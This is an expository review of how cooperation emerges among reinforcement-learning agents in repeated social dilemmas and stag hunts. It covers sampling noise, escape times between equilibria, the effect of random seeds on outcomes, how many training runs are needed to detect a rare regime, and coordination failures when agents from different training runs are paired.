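But a lucky run of ten matching rounds raises the probability from 37% to 96%. Different moves are then unlikely, and each further match makes them less likely still. Starting from 37%, the probability that the players make matching moves in every future round is about one in 50, so they can fail many times before they eventually begin a run that never ends.

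This also resolves a puzzle that prompted the study by Izquierdo and colleagues. In some of the original experiments, every run locked into cooperation, even though defection always remains possible in the model. The study showed that mutual cooperation has a positive probability of continuing forever, about 44% if both players start with a 90% chance of cooperating.

How long the players take to escape depends strongly on the learning rate. In 1,000 simulated runs with a learning rate of 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a learning rate of 1/16, the players' chance of cooperating was still near 37% after 2,097,152 rounds. From that point, the probability that they match in every later round is only about one in 500 trillion, because each match adds so little to their chance of cooperating that they need a far longer run. They can escape without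 matching every time, but they still need a very improbable series of matches. In theory, players at both learning rates end up cooperating with probability 1.

The cooperation that follows is also fragile. When Izquierdo and colleagues had players carry out the wrong action in one of every thousand moves on average, unilateral defections occasionally broke up the runs of cooperation. Players with a learning rate of 0.5 soon returned to cooperation, but those with a rate of 0.25 usually needed many rounds. So slower learning lengthens the wait for both the first run of cooperation and each later one.

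The later paper *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* summarises the original results as showing that aspiration levels tend to promote cooperation if some outcomes exceed them and others fall short. If the aspiration level in the example is 0.5 instead of 2, mutual defection is satisfactory too, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both reinforce themselves. Among pairs that started out cooperating 90% of the time, about 70% ended in cooperation and the rest in defection.

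Simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues suggest that only mutual defection is stochastically stable in this version once players can make mistakes. A player who defects by mistake during mutual cooperation earns 4 and learns to defect. During mutual defection, a player who cooperates by mistake earns 0 and learns not to cooperate again, so the pair can leave defection only if both cooperate by accident in the same round. Luck therefore produces lasting cooperation most easily if the players are dissatisfied with mutual defection.

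### Separating the effect of noise from other causes

Q-learners have no aspiration level, and mutual defection can be an equilibrium for them. Barfuss and Meylahn tested how much sampling noise adds to Q-learners' cooperation. The learners in their experiments use Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values the next situation by the agent's average behaviour there, including exploration, instead of by its best action.

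Barfuss and Meylahn used two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both with R = 1 and P = 0. One has T = 1.5 and S = −0.2. The other has T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, which makes it a donation game where the benefit is five times the cost. They removed two features of ordinary learning, gradual updates and sampling noise, and then put them back one at a time.

| Learning process | What is left to chance | How often it leads to win-stay lose-shift |
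|---|---|---|
| Each agent switches at once to its exact best reply | Starting strategies | At most 1/64 of starting points |
| Agents adjust their estimates gradually, with perfect information | Starting estimates | At most 40–50% of starting points |
| Agents adjust their estimates gradually, using batches of actual play | Starting estimates and sampled experience | Over 80% of 1,000 runs |

Under pure best replies, each agent has one of two moves after each of the four outcomes of the last round, which gives 16 possible strategies per agent and 256 pairs. The figure of 1/64 means that at most four of these pairs lead to win-stay lose-shift, whatever the payoffs, exploration rate and discount factor.

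Gradual learning considerably raises the share of starting points that lead to cooperation, even though nothing is random after the start. Barfuss and Meylahn found it striking that agents cooperate more when they don't fully use the perfect information they have. With a discount factor of 0.99, this effect requires both the learning rate and the exploration rate to be below about 0.1. At higher rates, more than half of the starting points led agents to always defect.

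In the noisy runs, agents updated after batches of 4,096 rounds in the first game and 2,048 in the second. The discount factor was again 0.99 and the exploration rate was 0.1, but the learning rate was 0.3. Without noise, agents with that learning rate would have ended up defecting more often than agents at the best settings, so comparing "over 80%" with "40–50%" probably understates the effect of noise.

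High cooperation took about 100,000 rounds with batches and a million without. With a batch size of 4,096, agents update only about 24 times in 100,000 rounds. But we can't attribute the whole difference in speed to batches, because the agents that updated after every round also had a lower learning rate (0.1), a lower discount factor (0.98) and a tenth of the exploration (0.01). In further tests, Barfuss and Meylahn found that agents learned more slowly when they explored very little.

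These tests varied the learning rate, exploration rate and batch size, with batches from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. At many settings, nearly all runs were in win-stay lose-shift after two million rounds. An exploration rate of 0.3 led to low cooperation, and faster learning sometimes did too. Batch size had no consistent effect, although at moderate learning and exploration rates, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds produced high cooperation quickly.

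### How a large batch can still be noisy

Averaging over thousands of rounds still leaves enough noise to change a learner's strategy, because some situations hardly ever occur among defectors. A batch of 4,096 rounds therefore contains far fewer than 4,096 observations of the moves made in those situations.

Suppose both agents in the first game always defect, except when they explore. With an exploration rate of 0.1, each cooperates in one round out of 20, so both cooperate in one round out of 400. An agent cooperates again in the next round one time in 20, which happens about once every two batches on average. The agent's estimate of this move therefore often depends on a single observation, or isn't updated at all.

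Suppose both agents happen to cooperate twice in a row. On average, cooperating after mutual cooperation earns each of them −0.14 and defecting earns 0.075, so defecting is better by 0.215. But the second time they both cooperate, each receives 1 instead of −0.14. If this is the only observation of that move in the batch, it raises the estimate by 0.3 × 1.14, or about 0.34, which is enough to reverse the preference. Both agents receive the same reward, so both can switch at the same time.

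They would then be playing grim trigger. But grim trigger is not an equilibrium at this exploration rate and discount factor, so the agents don't keep playing it. This fits the simulations, in which the share of runs in grim trigger first rose and then fell as win-stay lose-shift became more common. Two joint accidents in a row happen about once in 160,000 rounds, and cooperation spread on roughly the same time scale.

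Barfuss and Meylahn did not trace individual escapes, and they write that a formal treatment of the fluctuations is lacking. This route is an inference from their settings. It would explain why batch size has no simple effect, since a larger batch contains more lucky coincidences but also more ordinary observations that dilute them. But it can't explain the runs with an exploration rate of 0.01, where two joint accidents in a row would occur about once in 1.6 billion rounds. Those agents rarely visited some situations, so they may have cooperated because of starting estimates they had not yet revised.

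Pairs that play win-stay lose-shift get more balanced evidence. With the same exploration rate and a batch of 4,096 rounds, even the rarest combination of situation and move occurs about ten times per batch, so a single misleading observation has less influence. The noise is stronger in defection than in cooperation, which would help agents leave defection and remain in cooperation.

### How the waiting time depends on the batch

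Geng and colleagues, in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived the waiting time for a simpler case, in which a Q-learner plays a one-shot stag hunt against an independent copy of its current policy. Since there is only one situation, the learner's preference depends only on z = Q(C) − Q(D), the difference between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting. The learner and its copy prefer to defect while z is negative and switch to cooperation when it rises above zero.

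In the derivation, G is how much worse cooperating actually is than defecting while both agents prefer to defect, and σ measures the noise in the agent's observations of that difference.

1. Each update moves z a fraction α of the way towards −G. It also adds a random error with variance α²σ²/B, where B is the batch size.
2. The pull towards −G and the random errors balance, so that z fluctuates around −G with a variance of about ασ²/(2B).
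3. To reach zero, z has to deviate by G. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the chance of finding it there is of the order of exp(−G²/(2 × variance)), which equals exp(−BG²/(ασ²)).
4. The expected wait is roughly the inverse of this chance, so its logarithm grows as BG²/(ασ²).

In the defecting regime, the two quantities are

G = (1 − ε/2)(P − S) − (ε/2)(R − T)

σ² = (1 − ε/2)(R − S)² + (ε/2)(T − P)²

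The first term of σ² comes from the agent's observations of cooperation. These are noisy because the agent cooperates only when it explores, so each batch contains only about Bε/2 of them.

In the easy stag hunt, with payoffs (8, 0, 2, 1) and ε = 0.1, a partner who prefers to defect cooperates 5% of the time. Cooperating with this partner earns 0.4 on average and defecting earns 1.05, so G is 0.65. The noise term σ² is 0.95 × 64 + 0.05 × 1 = 60.85. With α = 0.1, the exponent BG²/(ασ²) is about 7 for batches of 100 rounds and about 69 for batches of 1,000.

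These exponents come from the formula, not from simulations. With the same values, the full expression for the expected wait gives about 7,600 updates (760,000 rounds) for a batch size of 100 and about 3 × 10³⁰ updates for a batch size of 1,000. A long experiment would therefore show an escape at the smaller batch size, but in practice one will never happen at the larger.

The calculation for 100 rounds is a rough guide because the theory assumes that every batch contains many observations of both actions. With ε = 0.1, a batch of 100 contains about five observations of cooperation. Nearly all of them have a reward of 0 and a few have a reward of 8, so the errors are far from normally distributed. The rare large rewards push the estimate toward escape, so agents would probably escape somewhat sooner than the formula predicts.

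The assumption that the agent plays a copy of itself has the opposite effect, because when the agent changes its preference, its partner changes too. With two separate learners, if only one switches to cooperation, it earns little and usually switches back before the other follows. Both would have to switch by chance at about the same time, unless the same event changes both their preferences, as in the example with two joint accidents.

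Geng and colleagues also placed 105 learners on random networks where each agent took part in two, four or eight groups of three. The groups played a public goods game in which defection degrades the environment. Agents in fewer groups collected fewer observations between updates, and they reached cooperation sooner. Geng and colleagues regard this as consistent with stronger noise speeding up the escape from mutual defection, although the number of groups also changes how many partners each agent's behaviour affects.

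### Why noise can favour the riskier equilibrium

Where learners spend most of their time depends on how the escape from defection compares with the escape from cooperation. G and σ have different values in each regime. Geng and colleagues find that, when noise is weak, learners spend more time in the regime with the larger G²/σ². The following table shows the results of their formulas for the two standard stag hunts, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 and a batch size of 100.

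| Game | Regime to leave | G | σ | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy stag hunt | Defection | 0.65 | 7.8 | 7 |
| Easy stag hunt | Cooperation | 5.65 | 2.0 | 7,700 |
| Risky stag hunt | Defection | 1.85 | 3.9 | 224 |
| Risky stag hunt | Cooperation | 0.85 | 1.3 | 413 |

Sampling noise favours the cooperative equilibrium in both the easy game and the risky game, which has payoffs (4, 0, 3, 2). Uniform errors also favour cooperation in the easy game, but they favour the defection equilibrium in the risky one.

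The difference arises because agents have little evidence about the action they rarely take. Defectors have much noisier estimates than cooperators because the payoff of cooperation, which they rarely try, varies between 0 and 4 depending on the partner, while the payoff of defection, which cooperators rarely try, varies only between 2 and 3. In the risky game, the distance out of defection is about twice the distance out of cooperation, but the noise is about three times as large. With uniform errors, only the distances matter, because the errors are equally common in both regimes.

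When exploration is very rare, the condition for cooperation to prevail in a stag hunt with T > P becomes

(R − T)(R − S) > (P − S)(T − P)

In the risky stag hunt, the left side is 1 × 4 and the right side is 2 × 1, so cooperation prevails. In the main text of their paper, Geng and colleagues give a different condition, that cooperation be risk-dominant (R − T > P − S). This is sufficient because R − S is larger than T − P in every stag hunt. The formula in their supplement is weaker and also covers games where cooperation is not risk-dominant, including the risky stag hunt.

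The result also depends on the exploration rate, ε. As ε increases, learners in each regime get more evidence about the action they prefer less, and their partners behave more alike in the two regimes. In the risky stag hunt, the formula switches to favouring defection when ε is close to 0.2.

The result can also reverse if, as before, each agent receives an extra 100 whenever its partner cooperates. The distances G don't change, but σ rises to about 104 in defection and 101 in cooperation. Because the noise is now nearly the same in both regimes, cooperation is easier to leave, as the distance out of it is shorter. With batches of 10,000 rounds and the same α and ε as in the table, the exponent is about 32 for leaving defection and 7 for leaving cooperation. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation in this way therefore makes learners spend more time defecting, although it doesn't change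 the number of uniform errors needed to leave either regime.

The preference for cooperation is hard to test in the original risky stag hunt. With an exponent of 224, agents who start by defecting would never escape in any real experiment. Smaller batches would make escapes more likely, but the exponent is still 45 with a batch of 20, which contains only one exploratory move on average, too few for the formula to be reliable. Batches small enough for escapes to be observed would therefore be too small for the approximation.

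But the payoffs give a reason to expect the result to hold with smaller batches, at least for agents who play copies of themselves. While both agents prefer to cooperate, the average payoff from cooperation is 3.8. Once its starting estimates no longer matter, an agent can never value defection above 3, the most that defection pays. For it to switch, its estimate for cooperation has to fall a long way, and it has plenty of evidence about cooperation. A defector's estimate for cooperation, by contrast, can rise to almost 4 after a few lucky rounds. The normal approximation ignores these limits, so it probably understates how much harder it is to leave cooperation than to leave defection.

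No one has derived a comparable result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where Barfuss and Meylahn found the high rates of win-stay lose-shift. The stag hunt shows how uneven noise can favour cooperation, but the same may not happen in other repeated games or with other payoffs or learning rules.

### Cycles instead of lasting cooperation

Noise that takes agents out of defection can also keep them from settling on any other behavior. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, Galla (2011) studied two players who choose among always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0.1 for cooperating against a defector. Tit-for-tat's payoff was reduced slightly to account for its complexity. Always defect was the only strict equilibrium.

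Each player observes N of the other's strategy choices and calculates what each of its own three strategies would have earned against them. It adds each strategy's average result to that strategy's running score and chooses strategies with higher scores more often. Older results lose a fixed share of their weight at every update.

In the noise-free version, players with very good memories end up playing almost only always-defect. With moderate forgetting, there can be another stable point where they mostly use tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. Forgetting limits how far apart the scores can get, so players never abandon any strategy completely. Galla compares this to mutation in a population. If players forget almost everything, they choose nearly at random.

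With small samples, the players don't stay at the stable point. When Galla let them observe ten choices before each update, they moved back and forth between cooperation and defection for as long as the simulation ran. At these settings, players without noise spiral back to the stable point after a disturbance, but sampling noise disturbs them again before they reach it, so they keep circling.

The cycles resemble those that Imhof and colleagues found in finite populations, where the randomness comes from which members happen to be copied. Here there are only two players, and the randomness comes from the error in each player's estimate of the other.

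Larger samples shrink these cycles much less than they reduce escapes between equilibria. The size of the swings falls as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of observations only halves it. In the easy stag hunt, quadrupling the batch raises the exponent of the waiting time from 7 to 28, which makes escapes about a billion times rarer. A batch large enough to keep learners in one equilibrium practically forever can therefore still leave visible cycles around a stable point.

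Averaging over runs can hide such cycles. Galla found that the mean of 100 noisy runs closely followed the smooth path of noise-free learning, even though the individual runs kept oscillating, because they peaked at different times and the peaks and troughs cancelled out. An average cooperation rate of 70% could mean that every pair cooperates 70% of the time, that every pair alternates between high and low cooperation, or that 70% of pairs always cooperate and the rest never do.

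Agents can also cycle between strategies while continuing to cooperate. Geng and colleagues simulated a population that learned to play a repeated donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, choosing among 100 strategies that responded only to the partner's last move. The agents first favoured always defect, then tit-for-tat, and then a generous version that forgave about a quarter of defections. They then kept cycling among generous tit-for-tat, always cooperate and the reverse of tit-for-tat, but their cooperation rate stayed close to 100%.

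## Does the random seed decide the outcome for neural-network agents?

The seed decides the outcome in some games, but in several well-known experiments, training led to defection on essentially every seed. A seed can only decide between outcomes that training reaches from typical starting weights, and the range of starting weights that leads to cooperation is sometimes so small that dozens of seeds miss it. Many experiments also use only three to ten seeds, so cooperation that occurs in a minority of runs can easily go unnoticed.

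### What a seed fixes

A neural network has many adjustable weights, which usually start at random values. In *DICE* (2026), a study of coordination among language-model agents, each seed controls the initial weights, the order of the training data and the sampling of the agents' behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other sources of randomness, including exploration, random events in the environment and the order in which a learner revisits stored experience.

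A random seed does not control the order in which a graphics processor performs its calculations. That order can vary slightly between runs, which changes the rounding. Two runs with the same seed can therefore diverge, and near the edge of a basin a tiny difference may be enough to change the regime. Learners that use tables are easier to reproduce. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) reports that retraining all the agents from the same seeds on a second machine gave exactly the same statistics for every seed.

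The seed has no effect on an algorithm that does no random sampling. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compares methods that solve zero-sum games from a fixed starting strategy, using exact values. Two of these methods each gave the same result on all four seeds but selected different equilibria from each other, so the difference came from the update rule alone.

Changing the seed of a neural-network run usually changes both the initial weights and the later sampling, so we can't tell which of them decided the outcome by varying only the seed. Separating their effects would require keeping one fixed while varying the other.

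Different weights can also produce nearly the same behaviour. If the weights in a network's last layer start small, the network gives every action about the same probability, whatever the seed. All runs then begin with similar behaviour, as with the hundred agents who chose their first strategy by tossing a coin, and the starting weights matter little.

### Training that keeps ending in defection

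Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested whether self-play finds cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their agents learned by policy gradient and remembered only the last round. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Each game began as if both players had just cooperated, which favours strategies like grim trigger.

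With a temptation payoff of 1.5, grim trigger is an equilibrium if the game continues with a probability above 1/3, and win-stay lose-shift if the probability is above 1/2. So cooperation was easily sustainable. But self-play found it robustly only when the temptation payoff was 0.5, less than the reward for mutual cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe cooperation as dominant in that case, meaning that it pays more whatever the partner does. (By their payoff formula, the case would be a stag hunt, but in either reading there is no temptation to defect.)

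They explain that simple defection often has a larger basin of attraction than strategies that maintain cooperation. Under their payoff formula, a lone cooperator loses 2.25 when the temptation payoff is 1.5, so defecting against a partner who moves at random earns 1.375 more per round than cooperating. This pushes all learners that begin with roughly random policies towards defection before either partner has learned to reward cooperation.

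The size of that loss may also explain why Barfuss and Meylahn found much more cooperation. In one of their games, the other three payoffs were the same, but a lone cooperator lost only 0.2. The learning algorithms also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained neural networks on two more complex games. In Coins, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but if an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Over 100 training runs, selfish agents learned to take every coin and averaged 2 points per game. Agents trained to maximise their joint score averaged 68. In a version of the video game Pong where an agent loses more by conceding a point than it gains by scoring one, 18 selfish runs also led to competitive play.

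These results are weaker evidence about basins than those from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The networks saw the current state of the game but had no memory of how the partner had behaved. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that agents cannot maintain cooperation without such memory, so no number of seeds would have produced lasting cooperation.

A discount factor that is too low also rules out cooperation, and researchers routinely overlook this, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). The discount factor is worth checking before attributing defection to an unlucky seed or a weak algorithm.

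Newer networks with memory can still fail to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that take into account the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up in mutual defection, in results averaged over ten seeds. Agents that played half of their games against randomly drawn fixed strategies learned to cooperate. The choice of training partners decided the outcome here, apparently regardless of the random seed.

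### Changing the payoffs instead of the seed

If only a small share of starting points leads to cooperation, researchers can try many more seeds or train the agents in a different game first. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* compares these approaches in stag hunts.

As noted earlier, the paper proves that ordinary policy gradient rarely finds cooperation when S is low. Two learners who both start below the break-even share learn to defect, so if their starting probabilities of cooperating are uniformly random, the chance of cooperation is at most 1 minus the square of that share. For R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1, this gives:

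| Payoff for cooperating alone (S) | Break-even share | Chance of cooperation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6/7 | 27% |
| −20 | 21/22 | 9% |
| −50 | 51/52 | 4% |
| −100 | 101/102 | 2% |

The researchers also trained agents on these four games with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, using ten seeds per game. The agents rarely learned to cooperate, and did so less often as S fell. If the 2% limit also applies to PPO, the chance that none of ten runs of the last game would reach cooperation is at least 82%.

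Reward randomisation trains agents on several copies of the game with randomly altered payoffs, then tests their strategies in the original game. A quarter of random payoff tables make cooperation dominant. Another quarter have both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria, and by symmetry half of those runs end in cooperation. Each altered game therefore leads to cooperation with probability 3/8, close to the 0.4 in the paper's second theorem. With ten altered games, agents learn to cooperate in at least one about 99% of the time. Reaching the same probability by restarting training on the original game with S = −100 would take more than 230 runs.

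Cooperation can persist when the original payoffs return because it is also an equilibrium under those payoffs. The agents had only lacked a good way to reach it.

The paper reports similar results for Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller cells. Two agents can corner prey together, but the larger agent can also eat its partner. With ordinary training, the agents cooperated occasionally at first. Then one attacked the other by accident and received a large immediate reward, and eventually both learned to keep apart. The timing of the first attack was random, but learning then pushed the agents in the same direction.

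One comparison method trained as many policies in parallel as reward randomisation did, but left the payoffs unchanged. In the standard version of Agar.io, it found about as much cooperation as reward randomisation. In a version where agents lost no points for being eaten, it found none and earned 3.3 per game, while reward randomisation followed by further training in the original game earned 8.9. Because these experiments used only three seeds per method, they support the claim that cooperation is hard to find more strongly than the claim that ordinary training never finds it.

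Chance still affected what agents learned under the altered payoffs. In a grid game where two agents hunt a monster, both agents often learned to wait for it in a corner under one set of altered payoffs. Occasionally, they learned to meet and chase it together under the same payoffs, which earned more.

### Results seed by seed

Some recent studies report how individual runs ended, or at least how many ended in cooperation. The first four rows below come from Shcherbinin and colleagues, and the last comes from Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a set of environments where agents' interests are partly shared and partly opposed.

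| Experiment | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, policy gradient without a network | 100 | 27% cooperate |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, policy gradient without a network | 100 | 8% cooperate |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, neural networks | 25 per method | Collapse to defection |
| Overcooked, neural networks | 25 per method | Median score of zero, a few successful runs |
| Platform ecosystem, neural networks | 16 per algorithm | Two apparent clusters of scores |

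The second and third rows don't establish that neural networks make cooperation less likely. If each run had an 8% chance of cooperating in both cases, all 25 runs in a set would defect about one time in eight. The two versions of the game also weren't identical.

Overcooked is a cooking game in which the agents share the same goal, so it tests whether they can coordinate when none of them gains by defecting. Shcherbinin and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with several variants that account for learning. The highest-scoring variant averaged 4.77, against 3.10 for ordinary PPO. But one of its 25 runs scored 117, and the other 24 averaged less than 0.1. Ordinary PPO had a lower average but succeeded more reliably.

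When Pant and Yu increased the number of seeds used to train their agents from seven to ten, the average scores of four algorithms in the platform environment fell by 59–93%. The scores seemed to form a low cluster around 2,500–3,400 and a high one around 42,000–117,000, with nothing in between. If so, most of the first seven seeds had produced scores in the high cluster.

Before claiming two regimes, Pant and Yu applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from any distribution with a single peak. The test supported two clusters for two algorithms (p = 0.004 and p = 0.005) but not for a third (p = 0.35), even though the third algorithm's scores showed a similar gap. With 16 runs, the test may have missed a second peak, so Pant and Yu overstate the result when they describe the third algorithm's scores as having a single, wide peak.

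For their positive results, Pant and Yu reached 16 runs per algorithm by combining runs in which agents received different kinds of reward, such as their own payoff or the group's average. If the type of reward affects the scores, it could create two clusters even when the seed has no effect. The clusters are also based on scores, so they don't directly show which agents cooperated.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found that the seed strongly affected outcomes in a simulated economy where a government learns to set taxes for 100 households. Sharma trained the government on 22 seeds, with and without the option of paying a universal basic income. Average GDP in the two versions correlated at 0.92–0.99 across seeds. Changing the seed typically changed GDP much more than adding the basic income did.

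Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes and that the seed largely determines which one. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would be just as high if the seed shifted the results gradually, without separate regimes.

### How many runs reveal a second regime?

If a fraction q of runs cooperates, n independent runs will all miss cooperation with a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ.

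| Share of runs that cooperate | Missed by 3 runs | By 5 runs | By 10 runs | By 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
| 8% | 78% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 36 |
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 149 |

Each run counts as one observation here, however many agents it contains. In the shared-network experiment described earlier, the 900 agents in each run learned together, so the 30 seeds gave 30 observations rather than 27,000.

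The same reasoning applies when every run defects. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, a standard way of estimating a probability from a small number of successes and failures. If none of 50 seeds reaches a given result, the 95% interval for the chance that a new seed will reach it is 0–7.1%. With five seeds, the same formula gives 0–43%. If two of ten runs cooperate, the interval is about 6–51%, so the experiment shows that both regimes exist but gives only a rough estimate of how common each is.

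General advice on seeds mostly concerns average scores. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the margin of error fell from about 90% of the average with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. *CRAX* concludes that further seeds add little on most tasks, though its main results use ten. But on two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 contradicted them.

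Five runs may be enough to estimate an average if all runs behave similarly. They are too few to rule out a second regime.

Comparing two training methods takes even more runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, calculates that if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per method and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99.

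Detecting a difference takes far more seeds if every run either cooperates fully or defects fully. When half of the runs cooperate, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. By the same method, detecting an increase from 50% to 55% then takes about 1,560 seeds per method, and detecting an increase from 50% to 70% takes about 90.

Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce these numbers. In Sharma's simulation, comparing runs with the same seed cut the margin of error for the estimated effect of basic income on wealth inequality to about a fifth of its size. This helps only if a seed has similar effects under both methods, which may not be true if the change affects which regime the agents enter.

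Shcherbinin and colleagues also compared a learning-aware method with another method from the same starting policies, using 441 pairs of policies in the stag hunt. Of these pairs, 72 mostly failed with the other method but mostly succeeded with the learning-aware one, and no pair did the reverse. This comparison showed the difference more clearly than their separate estimates for the two methods, which were based on 100 seeds and had overlapping intervals.

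### Which summaries hide the split?

Like the average of Galla's noisy runs, an average cooperation rate can hide what individual runs do. The standard deviation between runs shows how much they differ. At an average of 50%, it is close to zero if all agents cooperate half the time, but 50 percentage points if agents always cooperate in half of the runs and never in the rest. Many papers instead plot a confidence interval for the average, which narrows as the number of runs grows. With 100 runs split evenly between full cooperation and none, the interval is about 40–60%, and no run falls within it.

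The interquartile mean discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so it completely hides a regime that only a few runs reach. If four of 20 runs cooperate fully and 16 defect, it discards all four and gives a cooperation rate of zero. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues proposed this measure in 2021 after showing that apparent improvements in comparisons based on five runs per task were often noise. The measure is useful for judging an algorithm's typical score, but not for finding out whether a rare regime exists.

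*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends bootstrap intervals for skewed results. Researchers compute these by repeatedly resampling their existing runs and measuring how much the average varies. But if all five runs defected, every resample contains only defecting runs, so the interval for cooperation is exactly 0–0%, even though five runs can't rule out cooperation under other seeds. A Wilson interval for the share of cooperative runs avoids this problem.

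The simplest remedy is to plot each run's final cooperation rate as a separate point and count the runs in each regime. Counting them requires a cut-off for what qualifies as cooperation. Shcherbinin and colleagues tried five cut-offs between 0.78 and 0.86 and reached the same conclusion with each.

### When a run ends too early

A run may also end before a slow switch happens. Suppose all runs start in defection and switch to cooperation after a million rounds on average, with the same chance in every round. If training stops after 200,000 rounds, about 18% of runs will be cooperating. This looks just like the result of a game in which 18% of starting points lie in the cooperative basin.

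Longer training can distinguish the two explanations. If the starting points alone decide the outcome, the share stays at 18%. If agents are still switching, it rises to about 33% after 400,000 rounds.

Deep learners also fluctuate late in training, so the last measurement of a run can be misleading. In the single-agent experiments of *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the scores of a typical deep Q-network run still had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 of 501 measurements. Averaging several late measurements from each run reduces this noise. But if a run switches between high and low cooperation during that period, the average will be a moderate level that the agents never had, so it helps to check the individual measurements first.

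## What happens when agents with different training histories meet?

Two training runs can both end in full cooperation, yet agents from one run may fail to cooperate with agents from the other because each run has settled on its own way of cooperating. Pairing agents from different runs reveals this problem, but counting the cooperative runs does not. Changing partners during training can prevent some of these failures. In repeated dilemmas, it can also lead selfish learners out of mutual defection, but only under certain conditions.

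### Arbitrary conventions

Suppose two robots approach each other in a narrow corridor, and each keeps to its own left or right. If both make the same choice, they pass and each get a reward of 1. Otherwise they block each other and get 0. Neither side is better, so small random differences early in training decide which one a pair settles on. Every training run ends with a perfect score. But if half the runs settle on left and half on right, robots from different runs pass each other only half the time.

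More complicated games contain many such choices. If a game has five independent choices with two options each, agents from different runs agree on all five in only one case out of 32.

Strategies for repeated dilemmas can clash in a similar way. Suppose one run of the standard donation game produces win-stay lose-shift and another produces grim trigger. Players from the two runs cooperate until someone defects by mistake, and both defect in the next round. After that, the win-stay lose-shift player alternates between cooperating and defecting while its partner always defects, so it averages −0.5 per round and its partner averages 2. Two win-stay lose-shift players would have returned to earning 3 each after one round of mutual defection.

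### How much do agents lose with a partner from another run?

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this problem called joint-policy correlation. They trained two agents together in several runs that differed only in the random seed. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and recorded each pair's total reward. The measure is the share of reward that agents lose, on average, when their partner comes from a different run.

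The experiments used three kinds of grid game. In laser tag, an agent scores by hitting the other twice with a light beam, which sends the other to a new starting point. In gathering, agents collect apples. In pathfinding, both agents score when both have reached their destinations. The table shows average rewards with a partner from the same run and with one from a different run, and the percentage change between the two averages.

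| Game | Agents trained only with each other | Agents trained against a mixture of partners |
|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 → 20.0 (−34%) | 28.2 → 26.6 (−6%) |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.1 → 9.1 (−61%) | 27.0 → 23.5 (−13%) |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 → 5.7 (−72%) | 18.7 → 15.9 (−15%) |
| Gathering | 147.3 → 146.9 (−0.3%) | 139.7 → 138.7 (−0.7%) |
| Pathfinding | 108.7 → 106.3 (−2%) | 90.2 → 91.5 (+1%) |

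(For the middle map, the paper gives losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match its own averages.)

The losses in laser tag show that agents had adapted to the habits of one particular partner, not that an agreement to cooperate broke down, since agents in this game score by tagging each other. In gathering and pathfinding, agents lost almost nothing, presumably because neither agent's best behaviour depended much on what the other did.

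The right-hand column comes from a method that trains agents in levels. Agents at the lowest level act at random, and those at each higher level learn to play well against a mixture of earlier policies. On the largest map, three levels reduced the loss to 25%, five levels to 16% and ten levels to 15%. But in gathering and pathfinding, where the loss was already very small, agents trained this way earned less than ordinary ones, even with strangers. Training with varied partners can therefore lower agents' earnings, and is worthwhile only if they would otherwise come to depend on one partner's habits.

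The card game Hanabi provided a purer test, because its players share a single score. They earn up to 25 points by playing cards of five colours in the right order, but can see only each other's cards. Hints about colour or rank are limited, so players benefit from giving them extra meanings. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) compared agents' scores in self-play and in cross-play, where each agent plays with one from a different run of the same method. With a leading self-play method, agents scored 23.97 with their training partner and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

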